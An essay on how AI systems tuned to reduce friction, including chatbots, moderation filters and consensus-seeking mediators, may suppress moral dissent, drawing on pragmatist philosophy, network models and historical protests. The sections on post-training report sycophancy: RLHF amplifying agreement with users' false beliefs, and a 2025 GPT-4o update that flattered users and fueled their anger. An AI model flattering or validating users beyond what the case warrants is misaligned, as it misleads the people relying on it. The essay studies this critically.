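# How AI Systems Built to Reduce Friction Can Suppress Moral Dissent

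## What friction and moral dissent are, and why AI systems reduce friction

To dissent morally is to openly reject, on moral grounds, a practice or norm that most people, or the powerful, accept. Suppose a woman says at a family dinner that keeping pigs in crates is wrong and that everyone who buys the pork shares the blame. Few at the table agree. For this example, it matters whether she says this at all, how she words it, who hears it, and whether anyone has to answer her, but not whether she is right.

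People now try out opinions on chatbots, accept suggested wording for their messages, and post on platforms that filter and rank what they write. Some take part in consultations where an AI system drafts the group's conclusion. Developers build many of these systems to produce agreement, keep people calm or satisfy users. Critics fear that such systems weaken the open conflict through which people come to see that an accepted practice is wrong. Others think that hostility keeps people quiet, and that systems that make discussion calmer would let more of them speak.

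### What counts as moral dissent

*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* separates attitudes that people hold as preferences, as conventions and as moral convictions. People tolerate other people's preferences fairly easily, so "I don't care for pork" starts no argument. Conventions depend on what one's group does, as when a family has never eaten pork. A moral conviction feels to its holder like a fact about the world, so a woman who believes that eating pork is wrong will think it is wrong for the cousin carving the roast too. According to *Moral and religious convictions*, the best-replicated result in this line of research is that people hold moral convictions independently of authorities and peers, which helps explain why these convictions produce dissenters.

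Incivility is a matter of manner, such as insults or a contemptuous tone. Hostility is ill will toward a person or group. Both dissenters and their opponents can be guilty of either. Relatives who jeer at the woman, for example, are hostile and uncivil in defense of the accepted practice. Even if she states her claim as mildly as possible, it can spoil the dinner because it accuses the people who hear it.

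*Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) reports a study in which 47 meat-eating students were asked for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word. On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3, the students rated their own morality 1.60 on average and guessed that vegetarians who saw what the students ate would rate it −0.47. Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior tended to give more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

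In a second study, with 255 students, those who first thought about how vegetarians would judge them then rated vegetarians a little more harshly, 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale, even though no vegetarian had said anything to them. The same students also defended meat-eating slightly less, 4.92 against 5.15. Minson and Monin had not predicted that difference, and it was statistically significant only when they controlled for the ratings of vegetarians. The participants were students at private universities, and the effects in the second study are small. Still, if the discomfort comes from the accusation and not from its tone, softening the tone will not remove it, and a developer who tunes a system to minimize discomfort may end up suppressing the accusation.

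### Three kinds of friction

Friction is the resistance a person meets from others or from a system, such as disagreement, criticism, discomfort or delay. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) define it for psychology as difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They think a moderate amount helps people learn but too much overwhelms them, so in their view removing some friction is purely beneficial.

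Friction between a user and an AI system occurs when the system misunderstands, cannot do the job, or raises an objection the user did not want. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, lists poor communication, limited capability and differences in values among the sources of this friction. Friction also occurs between two people, as when the woman's brother tells her she is being unfair to farmers. On the scale of a society, friction is public conflict, such as campaigns, protests, boycotts and furious comment threads.

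A system can lower one kind of friction and raise another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal dilemma with either a chatbot set to affirm their views or a neutral one. Those who got the affirming chatbot then expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (an effect of 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26). In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

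These effects are small and concern personal dilemmas, not public wrongs. In a further test with 1,099 people, one affirming conversation did not make users blame the other party more. But the feeling of having talked enough is directly relevant to dissent. If the woman rehearses her case with a chatbot that agrees with everything she says, she may feel less need to make it at dinner.

People like this kind of ease. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist, said in a Stanford University report (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people."

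Public conflict can increase even as technology becomes easier to use. Wichers points out in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that social media platforms have at times amplified outrage because it keeps people clicking. People can scroll through the resulting fierce arguments with almost no effort.

### How ratings make an assistant agreeable

Software can become agreeable even if nobody wants to silence dissenters. A chatbot begins as a model that predicts text, and developers then shape how it answers in a stage called post-training. For questions whose answers can't be checked mechanically, such as the ethics of pig crates, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision: people's preferences between answers, and written scoring criteria called rubrics.

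Training on preferences goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with comparisons: a rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score r. In the most common version they fit the scores so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

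Equal scores mean that raters split evenly between two answers. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A scores about 0.41 higher. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores without changing its original behavior too much. In the idealized solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the developers optimize for high scores.

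This tuning can considerably amplify a slight preference among raters. For example, if an assistant agrees with a mistaken user half the time before tuning, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, the tuned assistant will agree 60% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 5.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm users more than the case warrants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one narrow form, endorsing a user's false belief. It proves that tuning increases this form exactly when, among the answers the untuned model would give, agreement goes together with high reward (strictly, with e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of tuning). Tuning may not increase it even if most raters mildly favor agreement, because a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly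 reject agreement can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer it. If the untuned model would nearly always correct the user, there is also little sycophancy to amplify.

They also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that included a user's wrong belief. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, larger samples made the output more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second.

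Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters lean toward agreement, but do not test them against each other. A rater may like an answer that feels supportive and spares the user embarrassment, or may simply share the user's belief. The difference is large for the pig claim. If raters reward support for whoever is asking, the assistant will tend to agree with the woman when she asks and with her brother when he asks, and neither will encounter the other's objection. If raters reward their own beliefs, and most of them buy pork without thinking about it, the assistant will tend to defend the accepted practice against her. Factual questions cannot settle which happens, and a moral dispute has no answer key to show how much agreement is too much.

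OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company went ahead. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. A user who meets no resistance from such a model could well be angrier going into the next argument with a relative.

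Commercial pressure also favors reducing friction, since people trust and prefer models that affirm them, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes newer training methods in which another AI model supplies the ratings, or a rubric specifies what a good answer contains. Whoever writes the criteria then decides what counts as a good answer. A rubric can reward candor about a disputed practice, but it can also reward warmth and balance, which may again produce models that reduce friction.

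### Group approval and the fear of abuse

Approval also guides AI mediators, systems that read several people's opinions and draft a statement they might all accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, built with the stated goal of maximizing group approval ratings (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model writes a set of candidate statements, 32 for instance. Another predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. A vote-counting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system runs a second round.

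The woman could be grouped with four contented pork buyers to choose between two candidate statements, one that holds buyers responsible and a milder one that calls for better welfare standards. If she prefers the first and the other four prefer the second, the milder statement wins four to one. Nobody has censored her, but a reader of the final statement may never learn that anyone made her claim.

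Wichers argues that a system that optimizes for consensus will underweight dissent whatever its designers intend, but this prediction is too hasty. Tessler and colleagues note that designers can choose a counting rule that amplifies minority voices, and in the 2024 experiments the revised statements incorporated minority critiques. There is also earlier evidence that individual contributions affect the group statement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, Bakker et al. (2022) secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result.

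Moderation reduces friction because operators fear abuse and the complaints it brings. Even in a research setting, Tessler and colleagues vetted their discussion questions to lower the risk of offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. This precaution seems reasonable, though it presumably kept some disputes from ever reaching a group. Wichers describes a voter chatbot from the Japanese party Team Mirai whose published code included a list of blocked terms. It is unclear whether the party knew about the specific restrictions. Operators hear from the targets when they let abuse through, but when a filter blocks a harsh but legitimate accusation, at most its author will complain, because the readers who would have had to think about it never see it.

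### The thesis and its rival

The case against frictionless AI is that AI systems reduce the friction people face, so people voice less moral dissent or fewer others hear it, and moral learning suffers as a result. Moral learning means that a person or society comes to hold better-supported moral views by finding faults in its present ones.

Each claim could be wrong independently of the others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that friction fell in one place but that people expected more of it in another, which complicates the claim about friction. Researchers can test the claim about dissent by counting how many holders of an unpopular view state it with and without the software, and how many other people come across it. Moral learning is far harder to measure, because people who disagree about pigs will also disagree about which change of mind was an improvement. *Can Generative AI help people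 navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) draws on John Stuart Mill for one reason to expect harm, which is that people who withdraw from such disagreements leave their own commitments unexamined.

According to the rival thesis, AI can lower friction and thereby increase dissent. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* cites organizational research finding that teams whose members feel safe to voice dissent are healthier and perform better. Unmediated debate can also silence people. Tessler and colleagues note that groups hear voices unequally and that some speakers adopt extreme positions to gain influence. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that social friction often comes from false beliefs about what others think. Perhaps two cousins at the dinner have private doubts about the crates, and each assumes that nobody else does. Software that showed the family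 its actual range of opinion would make it easier for them to speak, without telling anyone what to conclude.

Much therefore depends on what the software removes. The rival thesis should hold if it removes jeering, threats and the false impression of being alone, while the chain should hold if it removes the objection or the need to reply to it. One tool can do both, for instance a filter that deletes a threat against the woman and then deletes her accusation.

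Software can affect her claim at five points. First, she feels that something is wrong and perhaps discusses it with an assistant, which may agree with her, argue or calm her down. She then puts it into words, and a rephrasing tool may offer a politer version, or a civility nudge may ask her to reconsider before she posts. A platform admits the message or blocks it, often with the help of a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to strike people as rude, abusive or hateful. A ranking system decides how many people see it, and some of these systems favor posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Finally, an AI mediator may fold it into a summary of what the group thinks. Losses at these points multiply. If four claims in five survived each point, only about a third would survive all five. Gains multiply too, so a much larger audience from ranking can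 make up for a good deal of earlier softening.

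## Why moral learning may need conflict

If AI systems make the woman's claim about pig crates less likely to reach anyone, moral learning suffers only if other people would have learned something from the quarrel. The best-developed reasons to think people learn from such quarrels come from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s. Pragmatists judge beliefs by how they work in practice, and they hold that people rarely examine a belief until something disturbs it. Later philosophers added that power affects whose objections disturb other people's beliefs.

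### Doubt as the start of inquiry

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Peirce describes belief as a calm state that people want to stay in, and doubt as an irritation that they struggle to end. He calls this struggle inquiry, and says it stops once a person reaches a firm belief, true or false. Asking a question is not enough to start inquiry, which needs "a real and living doubt". On this account, people don't examine a practice that nobody doubts, however bad it is, and a system that stages dissent would have to raise real doubt to start inquiry.

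Peirce then compares ways of settling belief. Under the method of tenacity, a person repeats a belief and avoids whatever might unsettle it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a newspaper in case it turned him against free trade. Peirce thinks this method breaks down because people live among others who think differently, and sooner or later it occurs to them that other people's opinions may be as good as their own. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and punishes anyone who rejects it. Peirce calls this "the path of peace" and rates it far above tenacity. But he thinks it also fails, because no institution can regulate every opinion, and some people notice that they would believe something else if they had grown up elsewhere.

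Authority can suppress dissent without a censor. Peirce expected that where the law leaves speech free, respectable society will enforce uniformity of opinion itself, and that peaceful and sympathetic people will find it hardest to resist. A cousin who keeps quiet about the pork to avoid upsetting an aunt behaves much as he describes.

People can also talk freely and settle on whatever seems reasonable to them. Peirce objects to this method with a moral example. He imagines concluding, by conscience alone, that polygamy is licentious, and then learning that many Hindus resist Christianity because they think Christians treat women immorally. This shows him how much his own sentiments depend on accidents of upbringing, and he says that in some people, seeing this is enough to turn a belief into a doubt. In his example, the doubt requires contact with a serious objection but no hostility.

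Peirce prefers the method of science, in which people test beliefs against something their thinking cannot affect. Morality has no obvious equivalent, but John Dewey, a later pragmatist, offers a partial substitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey*, he treated knowing as one way organisms cope with problems, and ideas as things people evaluate by how they work in a given situation. He develops this view at greatest length in his *Logic* (1938), where, as Burke notes in *What is a Situation?*, "situation" is a somewhat technical term. Inquiry begins when a situation becomes unsettled, for instance because old habits stop working or demands clash, and it ends when people have changed the situation enough to act again. A family that can no longer serve a roast without an argument is in such a situation. It might change butchers, give up pork or work out why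 the woman is mistaken. The family did not have this problem until she spoke, although the pigs were already being harmed.

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey called conflict "the gadfly of thought". He considered it necessary for thought, but added that it does not always make people think.

### Whose objections get a hearing

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", Mill argues that silencing an opinion harms those who reject it even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct an error. If it is wrong, they lose the livelier grasp of the truth that comes from "its collision with error". By this reasoning, a filter that blocks the woman's post harms the pork buyers more than it harms her, even if there is nothing wrong with crates.

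Mill's argument protects her freedom to speak. Lowry (2014) explains in *Medina and Mill on Epistemic Interaction* that José Medina, a philosopher who writes about knowledge and oppression, also requires her listeners to be responsive, and separates knowing about another worldview from thinking about it. The brother can know that some people think eating pork is wrong without ever considering whether they might be right.

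Medina (2011), in *Toward a Foucaultian Epistemology of Resistance*, calls the useful kind of resistance epistemic friction. He defines it as mutual contestation between bodies of knowledge that rest on different norms, which raises the question of whose knowledge people have excluded or disqualified. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Ladelle McWhorter's history of racism. Between 1927 and 1972, the state of Virginia forcibly sterilized about 8,500 people, many of them poor or disabled. Their families remembered, but for decades officials and scholars did not treat those memories as knowledge. Friction began when researchers found the documents and set them beside the families' memories.

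Ann Ferguson's review of Medina's 2013 book *The Epistemology of Resistance* describes how Medina thinks such blindness arises. Privileged people can get by without understanding those below them, and they develop what he calls meta-blindness, a failure to notice their own blindness. Oppressed people have to learn how the powerful view the world, if only to avoid trouble, so they often hold two perspectives at once and notice where these clash. Medina asks everyone to acknowledge and engage with other perspectives, and to seek an equilibrium in which none overpowers the rest. Ferguson finds this idea of equilibrium vague. One of Medina's heroes is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat under segregation, and Ferguson asks what it would mean for Parks to balance her black pride against the racism she had absorbed.

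Elizabeth Anderson explains why better reasoning may not cure the blindness. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), she argues that moral principles are tools for settling social conflicts, so unequal power, such as that between a slaveholder and a slave, biases the principles as well as their application. She proposes two remedies. One is to correct bias, above all through contention by subordinated people, whose protests and refusals make the powerful deal with them as people who can make claims. The other is what Mill called experiments in living, in which people adopt a different norm and find out whether they can live with it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the interviewers compare this model of moral inquiry to scientific inquiry.

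Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, also proposes recognizing moral progress by judging the process that produced a change, without assuming in advance which norm is better. If people changed a norm by learning or discovering something, that gives some reason to think the new norm is better. At the dinner, an observer would ask whether the relatives had looked at how farmers keep pigs before they changed their minds, or had merely got tired of being scolded.

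Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) looks for a procedure to make moral progress "more systematic and sure-footed", as Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes it. Kitcher takes this project from Dewey. He distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which people ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have adopted society's judgments and don't complain. For exclusion, he recommends procedures for listening to people shut out of the conversation.

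If institutions did that reliably, people would need to fight less. However, the people who run a procedure also decide whom to invite. A 2022 review of *Moral Progress* opens with a television documentary's line about winning the vote: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." Pigs are a harder case because they cannot take anything or complain in words. The woman speaks for them without sharing their position, so she does not automatically have the special insight that Medina and Anderson find among the subordinated.

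### Agreement or lasting opposition

Pragmatists disagree about whether friction should end in agreement. Medina says that, on one common reading, Peirce regards differences of perspective as temporary and expects inquiry to bring people to a single view. William James expected differences to last but wanted people to use them to correct one another. Medina draws on Michel Foucault for a "guerrilla pluralism", in which friction also helps people unlearn what they think they know and need not end in harmony.

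Political theorists have a similar dispute. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher the Habermas Machine is named after, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that excludes nobody and is decided only by the better argument. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, replies that every actual agreement reflects some balance of power and leaves someone out. She wants democracies to turn enemies, who try to destroy one another, into adversaries, who fight over what freedom and equality require but accept each other's right to do so. She calls this kind of opposition agonism.

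Habermas and Mouffe are closer on dissent than this suggests. Habermas's test requires that people can say no without penalty, so an agreement that rests on intimidation or on leaving someone out would fail it. Mouffe's adversaries also observe limits, and agonism doesn't permit anyone to threaten the woman. The two differ over the disagreement that remains after a fair discussion, which Habermas treats as a reason to keep arguing and Mouffe treats as the normal condition of politics. Mouffe's theory gives a reason to keep the dispute about crates open and visible, but it doesn't promise that adversaries will come to hold better views. The pragmatists give a reason to expect people to learn from the dispute.

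### Testing the premises

The pragmatist argument depends on three claims: people who benefit from a wrong tend not to see it, reasons alone seldom make them see it, and conflict does.

The Virginia case and ordinary experience both support the claim about blindness, since most people who buy pork have never been inside a pig shed. But ignorance is only part of the cause. Ferguson asks whether Medina, by concentrating on mental vices, underestimates how far political and economic interests cause injustice. A farmer who has just paid for new crates sees the pigs every day and may keep them there because the alternative costs more, so describing how the pigs live would tell that farmer nothing new. People who are wronged do not always see clearly either. Ferguson describes how oppressed people can come to doubt their own worth when they absorb the dominant view of themselves, and where Kitcher's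 false consciousness is complete, no conflict breaks out.

The claim that reasons seldom work rests largely on history. Anderson finds that philosophical arguments against American slavery, including appeals to the Golden Rule, mostly failed to overcome the biases of its defenders. But one case cannot show how arguments fare in general, and a study of meat eating points the other way. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to a class unit on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Among those who studied meat, the share of campus food purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. A polite discussion therefore influenced some of the people who benefit from the practice. However,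 choosing a different lunch is much easier than giving up a labor force, so arguments may work only when they ask for small sacrifices.

Saying that conflict works can mean that it changes what people believe or only what they are able to do. A company that drops crates to end a boycott has not necessarily learned anything, but its customers and managers may learn from what happens next. If farms do without crates and the feared losses never come, this experiment in living gives people evidence they lacked before. Movements also produce ideas. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* treats movements from abolitionism to #MeToo as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. Yet a mob that drives a family out of a neighborhood also creates conflict, and it may well win. Since these tactics do not favor the side that is right, anyone who argues that moral learning needs conflict has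 to specify which kinds of conflict lead to learning.

### When a group agrees too soon

Conflict might also help, regardless of who holds power, by slowing agreement. A group that agrees too quickly can settle on a wrong answer even if all its members are honest and reason well.

*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of research on how communication patterns affect belief, illustrates this with a bag of marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. You go fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds. Add that draw to yours and the marbles are either tied at three each or lean four to two toward red. So you say red, everyone after you reasons the same way, and nobody learns what you drew. In laboratory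 versions, groups mostly behave as the theory predicts and waste much of their information, but when someone ignores the crowd and announces the color their own draw favors, the people after them benefit. At the dinner, cousins who praise the roast despite private doubts likewise keep those doubts from the others.

Zollman's best-known model adds the possibility that agreement stops new evidence from arriving. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively, so only C and D try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D both happen to get discouraging results, each of which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

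When the four pool their results, each multiplies their odds by (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or about 0.44. D's odds fall from 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94, to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. A, B and C end at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because further work on it gives them no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have dropped only to about 0.56, and D would have kept testing the new treatment.

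Zollman then simulated larger groups in which members start with random beliefs, choose the option they think is better, and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the people they are connected to. He compared a ring, where each person hears from two neighbors, with a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. The ring found the better option more often but took longer. Across all possible networks of up to six people, more connections generally meant faster but less reliable learning.

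Medicine has had a similar case. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and convinced most of his field that bacteria could not live there. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Few researchers pursued a bacterial cause of ulcers for the next two decades, and a Greek doctor who treated patients with antibiotics was eventually fined. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

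Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations under a much wider range of conditions. Zollman had set the success rates of the two options at 50% and 50.1%. With ten people who each made 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank as groups grew. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring got it 100% of the time and took an average of 1,977. Limited communication helps only when the options are very close, the group is small and each round brings little evidence, and otherwise just slows people down.

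Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Well-connected groups do better when members experiment more on their own, or when some members are biased and try to sway the rest. The second case seems much like a dispute in which one side can pay for advertising.

In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a group needs a period in which its members hold different beliefs. They suggest ways to create this period without hiding evidence, such as having some members stubbornly keep investigating an unpopular option, or requiring more evidence before settling a question. The period also has to end. In a later version of Zollman's model, stubborn starting beliefs worked as well as sparse communication, but when the two were combined, the group never agreed.

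The models are suggestive at best for the woman's case. Researchers can count recoveries, whereas her family disagrees about what would count as a success. The models also leave out insults, pressure and fear. Distance preserves the better option in Zollman's ring, because a few people keep testing it without seeing others' discouraging results. That is closer to a circle of animal advocates who meet on their own for years than to a fight at dinner, although the circle must eventually reach other people for them to learn from it.

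### Safety and entrenchment

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give reasons to think that conflict can narrow moral concern. Buchanan and Powell don't define in advance everything that counts as progress, because people can be wrong about morality. They closely examine one kind, inclusivity, which is the extension of moral concern to outsiders, including animals. They argue that human moral psychology responds to the environment. People who face violence, disease or scarcity and associate these with strangers tend to develop a morality that protects their own group. When people feel secure, more of them are able to care about others. False signals of threat have the same effect as true ones, which is why propagandists describe minorities as dangerous or diseased.

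If people extend moral concern more readily when they feel secure, a platform that keeps arguments calm could do more for pigs than one that lets arguments become furious. A farmer who believes that activists want to destroy the farm has little attention to spare for the animals. The theory is hard to test because societies that became safer usually also became richer and better educated. People can also feel safe without learning which of their practices are wrong. The people with the least to fear often benefit most from an accepted wrong, and Medina would expect them to be the most blind to it. The two accounts are compatible if security makes people able to extend their concern and they learn from objections where to extend it.

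Conflict can also harden mistaken views. Zollman's survey describes several models in which people learn from those they trust and come to trust those who agree with them. These populations split into communities that trust their own members and discount everyone else, even though nobody starts out hostile. People then give almost no weight to an objection from the other camp, however often they hear it. The survey also reports that some ways of preserving a variety of opinions are particularly likely to polarize a community.

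Resentment does not seem to rule out learning. In Minson and Monin's study, meat-eaters became slightly harsher toward vegetarians but also defended meat slightly less. A listener can dislike an accuser and still concede something, so annoyance is a poor guide to whether the listener is learning.

### When conflict teaches

The objections narrow the pragmatist argument without refuting it. Conflict seems most likely to teach when it gives the other side something they did not have, such as testimony, an unfamiliar comparison or a working alternative. One account from a worker in a pig shed may therefore teach them much more than hearing "shame on you" for the hundredth time. This is true even if the worker is furious, because anger can carry information whether or not it is justified.

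Someone on the other side also has to respond. Lowry's distinction applies to a family that has learned to say "we know how you feel about pork" and pass the gravy, because they have heard the objection but stopped thinking about it. Her relatives can respond without conceding, by giving a reason that the woman can challenge in turn. This requires that neither she nor her relatives fear for their jobs, homes or safety, and that they trust each other enough to count what the other says as evidence. Strangers online often lack this trust, which is common in families.

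Educating opponents also burdens the people who do it. *Do You Not See the Reason for Yourself?* argues that members of oppressed groups may reasonably refuse that burden, and that their withdrawal can itself create friction because it gives privileged people's ignorance fewer opportunities to reproduce itself. Protest may also be worthwhile for protesters when nobody in power listens. In *The Intrinsic Value of Protest* (2026), Medina and Gâlgău discuss it as a way for oppressed people to empower themselves as knowers, and stress that liberation often takes many generations. Few people who begin such a conflict can therefore expect to see what others learn from it.

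## Disruptive protest in past moral reforms

Unlike the protesters at the time, historians know how past moral disputes ended. In Jamaica in 1831, in the US House of Representatives in 1836 and in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, people in authority tried to end a dispute over a practice that almost everyone now condemns. These cases give a rough test of whether calming such disputes slows moral change.

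### The Jamaican revolt

Britain banned its subjects from the slave trade in 1807 but kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies. At Christmas 1831, enslaved people in western Jamaica stopped work, led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist preacher. According to COVE's *The Baptist War*, they were striking for higher wages, and the strike turned violent on December 27, when the Kensington estate was burned. Nearly 60,000 people joined in, a fifth of the island's enslaved population.

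Militia and regular troops took several weeks to put the revolt down. J. R. Ward's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (2022) reports that they killed around 500 enslaved people and that the rebels damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates. The Gazette's *This month in history* gives a similar total, with over 200 dead in the revolt and over 300 executed afterwards. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* gives a much higher figure of about 900 dead before the executions. Fourteen planters died. The authorities hanged Sharpe on May 23, 1832, and a week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition. Dozens of witnesses testified, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

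Ward attributes the 1833 measure to the revolt and a wish to prevent further disorder. But King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica* describes a movement towards emancipation already "gathering pace" by 1831, so the revolt probably hastened a change that was under way. A member of Parliament who feared another revolt could also vote for abolition without thinking slavery any more wrong than before.

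The better evidence of a change of heart concerns missionaries. Colonists persecuted the Baptist and Methodist missionaries who worked with enslaved people, and Haigh (2020) quotes a missionary memoir that credits the act largely to British outrage at this persecution. Haigh calls the memoir hagiographical and wrote a thesis to test its claim. If the memoir is even partly right, some people in Britain did learn from the revolt, but through injuries to fellow Christians they already cared about. It is hard to imagine a calmer protest reaching them, since the strike was calm and lasted about two days.

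### A rule for keeping the peace

The US House of Representatives tried to settle a dispute over slavery by refusing to discuss it. Jenkins and Stewart (2003), in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, trace the dispute to the summer of 1835, when the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed abolitionist literature to white southerners. Southern postmasters confiscated and destroyed it. The Society then began petitioning Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where the Constitution clearly gave Congress the power to act.

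The House could already dispose of awkward petitions quietly by sending them to a committee, printing them and ignoring them. James Henry Hammond of South Carolina wanted more, and moved that the House refuse even to receive antislavery petitions. After two months of argument, a committee under Henry Pinckney, also of South Carolina, proposed a compromise. The House would set aside every paper relating to slavery without printing it, sending it to a committee or taking any further action. The committee's stated reason was "restoring tranquility to the public mind". Martin Van Buren, soon to be president, supported the rule because he was building a party with both northern and southern members and needed to keep slavery out of its debates. The House adopted the rule by 117 votes to 68 on May 26, 1836, the date given in the National Archives' *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams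 holding the gag rule unconstitutional*.

The gag rule, as its opponents called it, made the number of antislavery petitions rise overnight, according to Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter in the Harvard Gazette's *Foreshadowing feminism* (2014). Women in particular feared losing their main means of political expression, and many who had only signed petitions began writing them and organizing canvassers. In a dataset of more than 8,500 petitions, Carpenter and Moore found that women collected at least 50% more signatures than men who canvassed the same places with the same requests. They argue that the work gave women skills and contacts they used in later campaigns.

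John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, kept the issue before his colleagues by asking the Speaker to rule on petitions one at a time. His opponents tried to censure him for presenting a petition from slaves. They failed, but the House then voted that slaves had no right to petition it. In the first four votes on the rule, between 1836 and 1838, the number of members opposed rose from 68 to 69, 74 and then 78. More northern members came to agree with Adams that stifling petitions was wrong whatever one thought of slavery, and the House repealed the rule in 1844, as the National Archives recounts.

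The American Anti-Slavery Society already had more than 400 chapters in 1835, before the House first voted for the gag rule, and its growth to over 2,000 by 1840 might have happened without the rule. But the rule gave abolitionists a second grievance, one that white northerners who cared little about slavery could share. According to Carpenter, most of the petitions asked only for mild, halfway reforms, so the House was suppressing them for their subject rather than their tone.

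This backlash offers some reassurance that smoothing over conflict won't silence dissent, but it depended on people knowing about the rule. The House debated it aloud, recorded the votes and ruled Adams out of order in public. When a ranking system shows antislavery posts to fewer people, there is no vote, and an author whose post gets little attention cannot easily tell whether it was suppressed.

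### Birmingham and the "negative peace"

In April 1963, police in Birmingham jailed Martin Luther King Jr. for parading without a permit during a campaign against segregation. Eight white clergymen had published a statement calling such demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and urging Black residents to press their claims in court and in talks among local leaders, "and not in the streets". In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied that he also wanted negotiation, and explained what had happened when his allies tried it.

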